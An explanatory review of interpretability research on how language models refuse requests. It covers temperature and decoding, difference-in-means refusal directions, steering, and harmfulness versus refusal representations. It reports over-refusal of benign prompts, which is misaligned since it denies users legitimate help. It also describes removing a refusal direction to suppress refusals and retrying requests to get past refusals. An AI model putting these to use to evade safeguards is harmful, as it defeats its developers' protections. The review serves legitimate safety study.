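# Is refusal in language models a sharp boundary or a graded one?

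## What does it mean for refusal to be sharp or graded?

Chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude answer most requests, but developers train them to refuse when an answer could help someone do harm. "How do I kill a Python process?" is a routine programming question about how to stop a running program. "How do I kill a person?" shares nearly all of its words, but a model should refuse it. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) collects contrasts of this kind, with 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones in vocabulary and 200 unsafe counterparts made by editing the safe prompts as little as possible.

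Other requests fall between those two. Someone might ask how to kill weeds, a rat in the attic, or a neighbour's barking dog. Somewhere along that series a model stops answering and starts refusing. It might answer every request up to some point and refuse every request after it. Or the change might spread over several requests, with more warnings, vaguer answers, or a growing share of refusals when many people send the same question. "Sharp" and "graded" can describe any of these patterns, or something inside the model that readers of its answers don't see. Telling these meanings apart takes some knowledge of how a model produces an answer.

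### From a request to an answer

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary based on the conversation so far. The software picks one and appends it to the text, and the process repeats. A typical chat model generates a refusal such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" in the same way as any other answer, with no separate step that decides whether to refuse.

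Inside the model each token becomes a vector, meaning a list of numbers, usually thousands of them. The vector passes through a stack of layers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the update at one layer as a sum:

new x = x + attention(x) + feedforward(x + attention(x))

The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward block transforms each token's vector separately. Both blocks add their output to the vector. Researchers call the running total the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation. The activation at the last token of a request can carry information about the whole request, possibly including how harmful it is.

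After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into one score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores, called logits, can be any real number. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, work through the phrase "So long and thanks for" with a four-word vocabulary. Logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 44%, 33%, 15% and 8%.

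There are two basic ways to pick from such a list. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "all", so in principle it gives the same text every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so "the" would come up in about a third of runs. Sampling is the usual choice in practice. It has a setting called temperature, which divides every logit before the softmax. In the textbook's example, a temperature of 0.5 raises "all" to 59%, and 0.1 raises it to 95%. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding.

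A standard model's computation is continuous until it picks a token, so a small enough change in an activation makes only a small change in the logits. (Models that route each token to a few of many sub-networks are an exception, because the routing can switch.) This means there is usually no jump, in the strict mathematical sense, before the token is picked. But a continuous function can be extremely steep, and we can only find out whether refusal is steep by measuring it.

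### Directions, probes and steering

An activation with several thousand numbers is a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, and a direction in that space is a way the point can move. One simple way to find a useful direction is to average the activations over requests that a model refuses, then subtract the average over requests that it answers. The resulting vector points from the answered requests towards the refused ones. Multiplying an activation by this vector, number by number, and summing the results gives the projection, a single value that measures how far the activation lies along that direction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, treats the idea that concepts correspond to directions as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

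A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property, such as "this request is harmful", from activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation and converts it into a label. Barez and colleagues stress that high accuracy shows only that the information is present. The rest of the model may never use it. A linear probe also assigns a continuous score to any activation, so a smooth harmfulness score is little evidence that the model represents harm in degrees. Where the in-between requests score would be more informative. If the requests about rats and barking dogs spread out between the two ends, the model represents something like degrees of harm, whereas two tight clumps with a gap between them would suggest categories.

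Steering changes a model's activations instead of reading them. The researcher adds a chosen vector v to the activation h while the model runs, giving h + αv, where α is the steering strength. If behaviour changes as predicted, the direction has some causal influence on it. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) added a refusal direction this way and got a model to decline to list the health benefits of yoga. Such a result doesn't explain the mechanism, because the added vector may disturb several things at once. Steering is still useful for studying boundaries because α can take any value, so a researcher can make much smaller changes than rewording a request allows.

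### Four separate questions

A single answer can combine refusal and compliance. Röttger and colleagues sorted responses by hand into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal. With its original system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's text), Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partially refused another 21.6%. For safe prompts that used figures of speech, it partially refused 68% and fully refused 12%. Asked about good ways of killing time at the airport, the model first declined to promote harmful activities and then listed ways to pass the time. It turned down one reading of the question and fully answered the other, so the answer was mixed but not really halfway between refusal and compliance.

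OpenAI has since deliberately trained models to give intermediate answers. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain that developers had traditionally taught ChatGPT's models either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on the user's apparent intent. For GPT-5, they instead taught three kinds of response: a direct answer, high-level guidance without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. During reinforcement learning, the reward for each response is its helpfulness score multiplied by its safety score. Both scores run from 0 to 1, so a borderline answer loses part of its reward instead of all of it. Whether a model gives intermediate answers therefore depends a good deal on what its developers rewarded. If researchers count these answers as refusals, the boundary appears earlier in a series of requests than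 if they count them as compliance, so it is safer to count them separately.

**How steeply does the probability of refusal rise?** Suppose a researcher arranges requests on a continuum from benign (0) to harmful (1), samples many answers to each one and plots the share of refusals. Psychologists call this kind of curve a psychometric function. The threshold is the point where the model refuses half the time. The boundary width is the stretch over which refusal rises from 10% to 90%, and a narrow width means a sharp boundary. A model that never gives a mixed answer can still have a wide boundary. Conversely, a model with three distinct response modes might jump from full answers to high-level guidance between two neighbouring requests.

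**Is the internal representation of harm continuous?** This question is about the model's activations. They could encode a finely graded estimate of harm even if the model switches abruptly from complying to refusing as requests become more harmful. Or they could represent requests as belonging to a few categories.

The point at which a model switches from answering to refusing may depend on the earlier conversation, because the model computes each token from all the preceding text, including its own replies. It might therefore respond differently to the same request after a run of mild questions than after a run of alarming ones. If the threshold differs depending on whether the requests move from mild to alarming or the reverse, the boundary shows hysteresis. A single curve measured with a fresh conversation for every request cannot show this.

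### A toy model in which the answers differ

Suppose that only two tokens can open a reply, "Sorry" and "Sure", and that the opening token settles the rest. Every reply is then either a flat refusal or a full answer. (Real models break this rule, as the airport example shows.) Let z be the logit for "Sorry" minus the logit for "Sure", and let τ be the temperature. With two tokens the softmax reduces to

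P(refusal) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/τ))

Now take seven requests of increasing harm, and let z rise by exactly one at each step.

| Request | z | Refusals at temperature 1 | Refusals at temperature 0.5 | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 5% | <1% | never |
| 2 | −2 | 12% | 2% | never |
| 3 | −1 | 27% | 12% | never |
| 4 | 0 | 50% | 50% | tie |
| 5 | 1 | 73% | 88% | always |
| 6 | 2 | 88% | 98% | always |
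| 7 | 3 | 95% | >99% | always |

At temperature 1, the chance of refusal rises from 12% at request 2 to 88% at request 6. Each reply is all or nothing, so the gradual increase appears only in the refusal rate over many replies to each request.

The last column uses the same values of z. Greedy decoding picks the larger of two logits, which amounts to a fixed cut-off at z = 0, so the output switches abruptly to refusal there even though z rises evenly. By the formula, refusal reaches 10% at z = −τ ln 9 and 90% at z = +τ ln 9, so the boundary is about 4.4τ steps wide. That is 4.4 steps at temperature 1, 2.2 at temperature 0.5, and zero under greedy decoding.

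So an abrupt switch under greedy decoding is very weak evidence of an abrupt switch inside the model. Röttger and colleagues set the temperature to zero for every model. Arditi and colleagues also used greedy decoding, and counted a completion as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". Both choices were reasonable for what the researchers wanted to know, but neither set-up could have recorded a 27% chance of refusal for a particular request. Sampling at temperature 1 would better distinguish an abrupt internal switch from a gradual one. If z stayed at −3 for the first three requests and then jumped to +3, refusals would go from 5% to 95% in one step, very unlike the curve in the table.

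Some designers have built the cut-off into the model. *Safe Transformer* (2026) describes a model with a "safety bit" that controls whether it helps or refuses. The model computes a continuous safety score for each prompt, with the decision boundary at zero. In the test set, safe prompts cluster at positive scores and unsafe ones at negative scores. The bit's training data pairs each prompt with a helpful response and a stock refusal, so it has no examples of anything in between. Ordinary chat models have no such labelled switch, and whether they contain something that works like one has to be tested.

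### Why the answer matters

One practical reason is over-refusal, the refusal of benign requests. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses the Python example to illustrate how a model may start rejecting harmless prompts that look similar to toxic ones when developers strengthen its safety training to reject more toxic prompts. The remedy plausibly depends on the shape of the boundary. If the boundary is steep but in the wrong place, the model refuses the same benign requests every time, and developers need to move the boundary. If it is shallow, moving it reduces wrongful refusals but increases wrongful answers, so developers need to make the model better at telling the two kinds of request apart. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) reports that over-refusal near the boundary fell sharply when closely matched pairs were added to the training data. Both requests in a pair concern the same event or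 institution, but one asks for a factual explanation and the other for advocacy.

The distinction also matters for predictability. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran 876 harmful prompts 20 times each on four small open models, varying the temperature and random seed. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts received more than one label across runs, where the possible labels were refusal, partial answer and compliance. One request for a copyrighted passage drew 10 refusals, 7 partial answers and 3 full ones. When the boundary is shallow, retrying greatly improves a user's chance of getting an answer. In the toy model, request 6 is refused 88% of the time at temperature 1, but a user has a 47% chance of getting at least one answer in five independent attempts and a 92% chance in twenty.

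Rewording a request, like retrying it, can change whether a model refuses. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) found models accepting one phrasing of a harmless request and rejecting a close paraphrase. An overall refusal rate doesn't show these contradictions because it counts each prompt separately.

Many safety test sets concentrate on clear cases. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025), for instance, presents a benchmark of 580 prompts, in which some types of unsafe prompt were made by removing or changing whatever made a safe one safe. This is a sensible way to check that a model distinguishes safe prompts from unsafe ones, but models can score equally well on clear cases whether their refusal boundaries are abrupt or gradual, and even if their thresholds lie far apart. Yuan and colleagues give an example of a less clear case. They gave o3, an earlier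 OpenAI model trained with refusals, two prompts asking for identical technical details of a circuit for igniting pyrotechnics. o3 fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise, but refused outright when the other was slightly more explicit about lighting the material at a distance.

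## How strong is the case for a single refusal direction?

If refusal depended on one quantity inside a model, researchers could study its boundary fairly easily by measuring that quantity for each request and looking for the value at which refusals begin. The main evidence for such a quantity comes from the experiments in which Arditi and colleagues made a model refuse a question about yoga. Their result has held up well, but later work has found other directions that also control refusal, and it isn't clear that any of them should be called *the* refusal direction.

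### Difference-in-means

Arditi and colleagues found their vector by subtracting one average activation from another, a method called difference-in-means, with harmful requests in one group and harmless ones in the other. They applied this to 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training). For each model, the steps were:

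1. Take 128 harmful instructions from public safety test sets and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions. Set aside another 32 of each kind for validation.
2. Run the model on every instruction. Record the activations at each layer for the tokens between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply, when the model has processed the whole request but has not yet written anything.
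3. For each layer and token position, average the activations over the harmful instructions to get μ and over the harmless ones to get ν. The candidate vector is r = μ − ν.
4. Use the validation instructions to choose, from all the layers and positions, the one candidate that best controls refusal while changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible.

They then added the chosen vector r to the activations at the layer it came from, for every token, which is steering with a strength of 1: x′ = x + r. They tested this on 100 harmless instructions that the models would typically answer, and adding r made the models refuse. Removing the component along r from a model's activations suppressed its refusals of harmful requests.

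The length of r matters as well as its direction. It equals the distance between the two averages, so adding r once moves a typical harmless activation to the position of a typical harmful one.

### A worked example

Two dimensions are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose that three harmful and three harmless instructions produce these activations:

| Instruction | Activation | Projection onto r |
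|---|---|---|
| Harmful A | (4, 3) | 4.8 |
| Harmful B | (5, 1) | 3.8 |
| Harmful C | (6, 2) | 5.2 |
| Harmless D | (1, −1) | −0.2 |
| Harmless E | (2, −3) | −1.2 |
| Harmless F | (3, −2) | 0.2 |

The harmful average μ is (5, 2) and the harmless average ν is (2, −2), so r = (3, 4). Its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, and dividing r by this length gives the unit vector (0.6, 0.8). The projection of any activation (a, b) onto this vector is 0.6a + 0.8b. For instruction A, the projection is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8.

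The projections separate the two groups cleanly, with averages of 4.6 and −0.4, a difference of 5. Adding r to the activation for D gives (1, −1) + (3, 4) = (4, 3), which happens to be the activation for A, so the later layers would produce the same output for both. In a real model, the thousands of other dimensions still encode the topic of the request, which is presumably why the steered model wrote about yoga while declining to help with it.

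A projection also discards information. The points (3.5, 0) and (7.5, −3) both have a projection of 2.1, halfway between the two averages, although the second point lies well away from both groups. If refusal depends on r alone, a model should be equally likely to refuse at either point. If other directions matter, the model could respond quite differently to them, even though a researcher looking only at the projection would call both borderline.

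### What the experiment leaves open

The evidence that r influences refusal is strong, because changing r could both increase and decrease refusal in models of very different sizes. The estimated direction also doesn't seem to depend much on the choice of prompts. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) re-estimated refusal directions from resampled prompts and compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The similarities stayed above 0.9, except in the early and middle layers of post-trained versions of Qwen3-8B, where they were 0.7 to 0.8.

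It is less clear what r represents. Arditi and colleagues compared harmful instructions with harmless ones, and chat models refuse nearly all of the first group and answer nearly all of the second. So the comparison can't distinguish a direction for refusing from a direction for detecting harm, which Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, found to be separate. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their direction might stand for "harm" or "danger". They describe their work as more of an existence proof than a careful study of how best to extract such a direction, so it doesn't rule out other refusal directions.

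### Many directions work

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for other refusal directions. They used gradient descent instead of averaging activations, starting from a random vector and repeatedly adjusting its numbers to reduce an error score. The score was high if adding the vector failed to cause refusals, if removing it failed to suppress them, or if removing it changed the model's answers to harmless requests.

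The optimised directions controlled refusal about as well as the difference-in-means direction or better, and had fewer side effects. Removing the difference-in-means direction lowers a model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular falsehoods. The drop was about 40% smaller on average with the optimised directions. The difference-in-means direction therefore probably captures some features that have little to do with refusal.

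The same team then searched for whole regions of directions. A cone of N dimensions contains every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ at least zero,

where the b's are perpendicular vectors of length 1. With b₁ pointing east and b₂ pointing north, for example, the cone contains every direction from due east round to due north. The weights can't be negative because a negative weight could cancel the effect. To test a cone, Wollschläger and colleagues drew 256 random directions from it and checked how well each one controlled refusal. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, all from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

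The number of dimensions in a cone depends partly on how many weak directions one is willing to accept, so I would not read "five" as a count of mechanisms. As the number of dimensions grew, more of the sampled directions worked badly, and this happened faster in the smaller Qwen models. In Gemma 2 2B, the benefit of extra dimensions levelled off at four.

Perpendicular directions may not act independently. Within one layer, removing the component along one direction leaves the projection onto a perpendicular direction unchanged, but later layers are nonlinear and can mix the two. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means one. When they removed it on 128 harmful instructions, the activations in later layers also pointed less strongly along the difference-in-means direction. Removing the difference-in-means direction had the same effect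 on the perpendicular one. Two perpendicular directions can therefore act through the same mechanism.

They therefore proposed a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions are independent in this sense if removing either one at every layer leaves the cosine similarity between the activations and the other direction unchanged at every layer. They added this requirement to the error score and found several directions that barely affected one another and still influenced refusal, though each new one was weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several of these directions together had a larger effect than removing one, whereas combining difference-in-means directions from different layers did not increase the effect. This is the study's best evidence for more than one mechanism, but it is weakened by the fact that every direction was optimised towards the same example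 answers and refusals, which the researchers had generated using the difference-in-means direction.

We should expect many directions to work, because later layers don't respond to every change in an activation. If they ignored the second number in the worked example, (3, 0) and (3, −10) would steer the model exactly as well as (3, 4). Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, prove that if some directions have no effect on the logits, infinitely many steering vectors give the same output at small steering strengths. They also tested five traits, including formality and politeness, in two models, and found that adding a random perpendicular vector to the steering vector made very little difference. In one case, two vectors with a cosine similarity of −0.54 had similar effects, although that would also happen if neither of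 them did much. Refusal was not among the five traits, but the proof applies to it too, so a vector can steer refusal without being the model's own representation of anything.

Wang and Miehling (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, define the steering dimensionality of a behaviour as the smallest number of dimensions that reliably controls it. For refusals that come from safety training, they found that one dimension is enough and that several distinct directions work comparably well. This supports both Arditi and colleagues' claim that a single direction can control this kind of refusal and Wollschläger and colleagues' claim that it is not the only one. For refusals in general contexts, they found that even five dimensions were not enough.

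### Refusing for different reasons

Models decline requests for many reasons besides harm, such as not knowing the answer. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found different directions for eleven types of refusal, but steering a model along any of them had much the same effect on whether it refused.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared two types of refusal more closely in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. They wrote 213 sets of four prompts, with each set sharing a topic and format. One template is "How can I find the phone number for [target]?" The target is fictional or otherwise impossible to look up in the knowledge-based prompt, and real but sensitive in the safety-based one. Each of these has a control prompt with a harmless, answerable target. For each type of refusal, they subtracted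 the average activation for the controls from the average for the prompts that call for refusal. This gives a direction for that type and removes most of the effect of topic and wording. They calculated these directions for three chat models and for three versions that they had trained further to make both types of refusal.

The two directions had cosine similarities between 0.70 and 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. Son and colleagues also scaled each direction to length 1 and split it into a shared part of length 0.92 to 0.95 and a type-specific remainder of length 0.32 to 0.39. These lengths follow from the cosine similarity, so they aren't further evidence of overlap. Son and colleagues defined the shared direction as the one halfway between the two, so a cosine of 0.70 (an angle of about 46 degrees) always gives a shared part of 0.92. Even two perpendicular directions would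 have a shared part of 0.71.

A probe trained to separate safety refusals from their controls was 81% to 86% accurate on knowledge refusals, about the same as on safety refusals. A probe trained on knowledge refusals was at least 95% accurate on knowledge refusals but only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. An axis fitted to one type of refusal can therefore be nearly useless for placing requests that a model refuses for other reasons.

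The type-specific difference stayed small through most of the network and grew sharply in the last layers. There, the shared direction favoured words such as "sorry" and "regret", while the difference between the two directions separated words such as "illegal" and "privacy" from words such as "presently". Son and colleagues call this "commit-then-specify" because, in their account, the model first commits to refusing and then settles on the grounds. This is plausible, but the late split might partly reflect how the two types of refusal are phrased, since the last layers are also where a model prepares its next word. The team also kept only the sets on which all six models refused and answered as intended, which removed the borderline cases that matter most for testing whether refusal is sharp or graded.

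*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) examines over-refusal, which is closer to the boundary. It uses principal components, which are perpendicular directions ranked by how much of the variation in the activations each accounts for. Over-refusals needed substantially more components than refusals of harmful requests to account for 80% of the variation, so one direction may miss part of what drives over-refusal. The result is only suggestive because activations also spread out when the prompts cover more varied topics, whether or not the model uses that variation in refusing.

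Another way to test how general a refusal direction is is to try it in other languages. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) did this with a direction from English, then with directions from three other languages. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, describes the transfer between safety-aligned languages as near-perfect. But when Ivanova repeated the test on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik added, directions from languages in which the model was strongly misaligned did not reliably change refusal in any language. *Minionese* (2026) concludes that refusal across languages is effectively one-dimensional. It also built cones, and by the third dimension the weakest sampled directions hardly separated harmful from harmless requests. These cones faced a harder test than the five-dimensional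 ones, because each direction had to work in many languages at once.

### Where the low dimensionality comes from

Why would a model with thousands of dimensions handle refusal in so few? Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, traces this largely to the words with which refusals begin. Developers teach models to refuse by training them on harmful prompts paired with refusals, many of which open with the same phrase, such as "I'm sorry". For the first token of a refusal, the gradient of the training error at the last layer is

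g = Wp − w_r

Here w_r is the vector that the model uses to score the opening token r, and Wp is the average of the scoring vectors for all tokens, weighted by the model's current predictions p. Training tends to move activations against the gradient, and so towards w_r. If every refusal starts with the same token, training pushes activations in the same direction for every harmful prompt, whether it concerns fraud or explosives.

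Labunets measures concentration with the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared sizes of a set of vectors along all their principal directions, divided by the squared size along the largest. It is 1 when all the vectors lie on one line. For the opening tokens themselves, the stable rank is 1 divided by the share of the most common opening. It is 1 if every refusal begins with "I", and 16 if refusals are split equally among sixteen openings.

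In OLMo 2 1B, the differences between activations for 60 harmful prompts and the average benign activation had a stable rank (roughly, the number of dimensions they span) of only about 1 to 3. Labunets then fine-tuned copies of the model to refuse the same 40 chemistry questions, using refusals that began in 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different ways depending on the copy. At the first saved point where each copy refused at least 60% of the time, copies trained on more varied openings had a higher stable rank, and removing a single direction suppressed fewer of their refusals. The experiment used one model with a billion parameters and a small set of harmless questions, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to large commercial models. Still, because only the refusals varied, it is fairly good evidence that the number of dimensions depends on the training text and not only on the concept of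 harm.

Other work also finds that refusal directions mostly come from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a chat model. The base version of OLMo 2 1B rarely refused, and difference-in-means yielded no working refusal direction in it. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that directions taken from base models generally fail to steer the post-trained versions. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) finds a weak precursor in the base model, about twice as similar to the final direction as the paper's chance baseline. It also finds that the final direction accounts for little of the variance in the model's activations.

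If this account is right, the single direction may reflect how a reply starts as much as any judgement of harm. The account could also explain part of the overlap between knowledge-based and safety-based refusals, which happen for different reasons but often begin with the same apology.

### Linear does not mean gradual

"Mediated by a single direction" is a causal claim that moving the activations along the direction changes whether the model refuses. It doesn't imply that the direction is unique, that it represents harm, or that the model computes refusal linearly. It also doesn't establish how quickly refusal sets in along the direction.

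The toy model with two opening tokens makes this plain. Its z was the logit for "Sorry" minus the logit for "Sure". At the last layer, each logit is the projection of the activation h onto the vector for that token (setting aside a rescaling step that most models apply first), so

z = h · (w_Sorry − w_Sure)

A model that could only begin its response with one of those two words would always have a single refusal direction at its last layer, whether z rose evenly with the harmfulness of the request or jumped from −3 to +3 between two neighbouring requests.

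Steepness along the direction can vary just as freely. Return to the worked example and suppose that refusal depends only on the projection p, with a threshold at 2.1:

P(refusal) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(p − 2.1)))

The constant k sets the steepness. Adding r with strength α to the average harmless activation, where p is −0.4, raises p by 5 for each unit of α.

| Steering strength α | Projection p | Refusals if k = 1 | Refusals if k = 10 |
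|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.4 | 8% | <1% |
| 0.25 | 0.85 | 22% | <1% |
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 38% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 2.6 | 62% | 99% |
| 0.75 | 3.35 | 78% | >99% |
| 1 | 4.6 | 92% | >99% |

Both columns describe a model with the same single refusal direction. Refusal rises from 10% to 90% over almost the whole distance between the two averages when k = 1, and over about a tenth of that distance when k = 10. Arditi and colleagues induced refusal by adding r at full strength, so they compared only the top and bottom rows. They also used greedy decoding, which gives an answer in the top row and a refusal in the bottom row for both columns.

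Wollschläger and colleagues' definition of a refusal direction requires the probability of refusal to keep rising as α increases. Both columns meet that requirement. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives an S-shaped curve for the probability of the steered concept in a simplified language model, with a position that depends on the prompt. The curves measured in language models steered towards concepts such as joy and evil were mostly S-shaped too. But an S-shaped curve can match either column, depending on how steep it is, so the shape alone doesn't settle whether refusal is sharp or graded.

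Having several directions complicates measurements of the boundary's width. Suppose refusal depends only on r, but a researcher steers along a vector that has a cosine similarity of 0.70 with r, like the least similar pair of knowledge and safety directions. Each step then moves the projection onto r only 0.70 times as far, so the boundary looks 1.4 times as wide. A width measured by steering is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher reports which vector they used and how long it was.

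## Is harmfulness encoded nonlinearly or according to context?

A refusal direction controls how a model responds, but the model must also detect that a request is harmful. Several papers describe this step, or refusal as a whole, as "nonlinear" or "multidimensional". The terms don't mean the same thing in every paper, and evidence for one meaning can be irrelevant to another.

### Four meanings of "nonlinear"

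In some papers, the claim is only that models encode harmfulness along several directions. A model might use one direction for violence and another for fraud. The encoding can still be fully linear. To show that there are several directions, researchers have to remove one and find that another still distinguishes harmful requests or still changes how often the model refuses.

Saying that the directions form a cone, as Wollschläger and colleagues found, is a slightly stronger claim, because random mixtures of the directions have to work too. A cone is an ordinary flat subspace, except that the weights on its directions can't be negative.

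Harmfulness would be encoded nonlinearly if activations for increasingly harmful requests followed a curve, so that the direction of "more harmful" differed between mild and severe requests. A nonlinear probe should then predict harmfulness on new requests better than a linear probe trained on the same data. The best steering direction should also change along the curve.

Gating means that the effect of harm on refusal depends on another factor, such as the role the model is playing. To show gating, researchers have to vary harm and that factor separately, and find that the same increase in harm changes refusal by different amounts depending on the factor. The model could still encode harm itself along a straight line.

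### Nonlinear computation with a linear result

Harm usually depends on a combination of words, as with "kill a process" and "kill a person". Let k be 1 if a request contains "kill" and 0 otherwise, and let p be 1 if the object is a person and 0 if it is a process. Suppose one layer holds k and p as separate features and the next computes m = max(0, k + p − 1), which a feed-forward block can easily do.

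| Request | k | p | k + p | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause a process | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kill a process | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Thank a person | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Kill a person | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The plain sum k + p puts "kill a process" halfway between the mildest request and the worst one, so a model that relied on the sum would tend to over-refuse. But m is nonzero only for "kill a person". If the layer adds m times some vector v to the residual stream, later layers can recover m by projecting onto v, so m is a linear feature even though the layer computes it nonlinearly.

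For other combinations, no weighted sum can separate harmful from harmless cases. Killing a patient and feeding a tumour are harmful, while feeding a patient and killing a tumour are not. If k is 1 for "kill" and 0 for "feed", and p is 1 for "patient" and 0 for "tumour", the harmful pair has (k, p) values of (1, 1) and (0, 0), and the harmless pair has (0, 1) and (1, 0). Both pairs average (0.5, 0.5), so difference-in-means would return a vector of zeros. One more layer could compute the combination and represent it as a linear feature, as before. A linear probe can therefore fail at an early layer and succeed at a later one in the same model, so claims about linearity need to specify the layer.

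### Harmfulness at one token, refusal at another

Chat software wraps each request in a template, a few fixed tokens that mark where the user's text ends and the reply begins. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) noticed that deleting the template tokens after a harmful prompt may stop a model from refusing it. They therefore compared activations at two positions, the last token of the instruction and the last token of the template.

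At each position they located one cluster of harmful requests that the model had refused and another of harmless requests that it had answered, then compared the model's mistakes with both clusters. At the last instruction token, harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused tended to lie closer to the harmless cluster, and harmful requests that it had answered tended to lie closer to the harmful one. At the last template token the pattern reversed, and both kinds of mistake lay closer to the cluster that matched the model's behaviour.

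The difference between the clusters at the last instruction token gives a harmfulness direction. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so Zhao and colleagues could not distinguish the two by refusal rates. They instead appended a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes. For a request about making a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction did not.

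This shows that the two directions have different effects. It is weaker evidence that refusal steering leaves the model's judgement of the request unchanged, because the refusal direction may push the model towards refusal-like words such as "No" regardless of how it judges the request. When the request was about making a bomb, adding the refusal direction also produced "No", which is the wrong answer.

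Orion Reblitz-Richardson repeated this test in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, with mixed results. Adding the harmfulness direction flipped 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it flipped 23% at first, but it flipped none in a rerun that controlled the size of the added vector and compared it with random directions. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, the harmfulness direction at the instruction token and the refusal direction at a later token had a cosine similarity of 0.16. When both directions came from the instruction token, the similarity was 0.977, because nearly the same prompts went into both averages. The low similarity therefore depends heavily on comparing different token positions.

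Rumbelow (2026), in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, reached a similar conclusion without fitting a harmfulness direction. The method groups nearby activations into regions without labels. Rumbelow applied it to 1,176 harmful and 1,176 benign prompts and called a region harmful if every prompt in it was harmful. In the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, at least 99% of harmful prompts fell in such regions at the best layer. These regions also contained 32 of the 34 harmful prompts that Gemma answered and 75 of the 78 that Llama answered.

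These models therefore answer some requests whose activations still resemble those of harmful requests. But nearly every harmful prompt landed in a harmful region, so the regions do little to predict which harmful prompts a model will refuse. The regions could also partly reflect writing style, since the benign prompts all came from Alpaca, which has its own style. However, a control that grouped prompts by their words alone put only 27% of harmful prompts in groups that contained only harmful prompts.

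A filter based on a model's internal representation of harmfulness does not always catch more harmful requests than the model's own refusals. Zhao and colleagues built such a filter, Latent Guard, which classifies a request by the cluster it falls in. On requests that used persuasion to get past Qwen2's refusals, it was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe text. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) reports less favourable results from comparing Latent Guard with the models' own refusals at equal false-alarm rates. At the last instruction token, the position that best isolates harmfulness, Latent Guard caught 23% of harmful requests, about 10 percentage points fewer than refusals did. At the last template token, it caught 44%, about 7 points more than refusals did.

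### One kind of harm or fifty-five?

Linear probes for harms as different as hate and scams can learn almost the same direction, even though harmfulness might have consisted of many separate concepts. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for each of 55 types of harm, such as racial hate, employment scams and weapons. In all but one layer, a single dimension accounted for at least 95% of the combined squared size of the 55 probe directions. If the directions have equal lengths and are all equally similar, the cosine similarity between any two is about 0.95.

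The design probably exaggerates the overlap. Each probe was trained on ten harmful prompts from its category and ten safe prompts from Alpaca, so all 55 could succeed by detecting the same differences between Alpaca and the harmful test set. The probes also averaged only 65% accuracy on other data sets, compared with 90% on held-out examples of the kind they were trained on.

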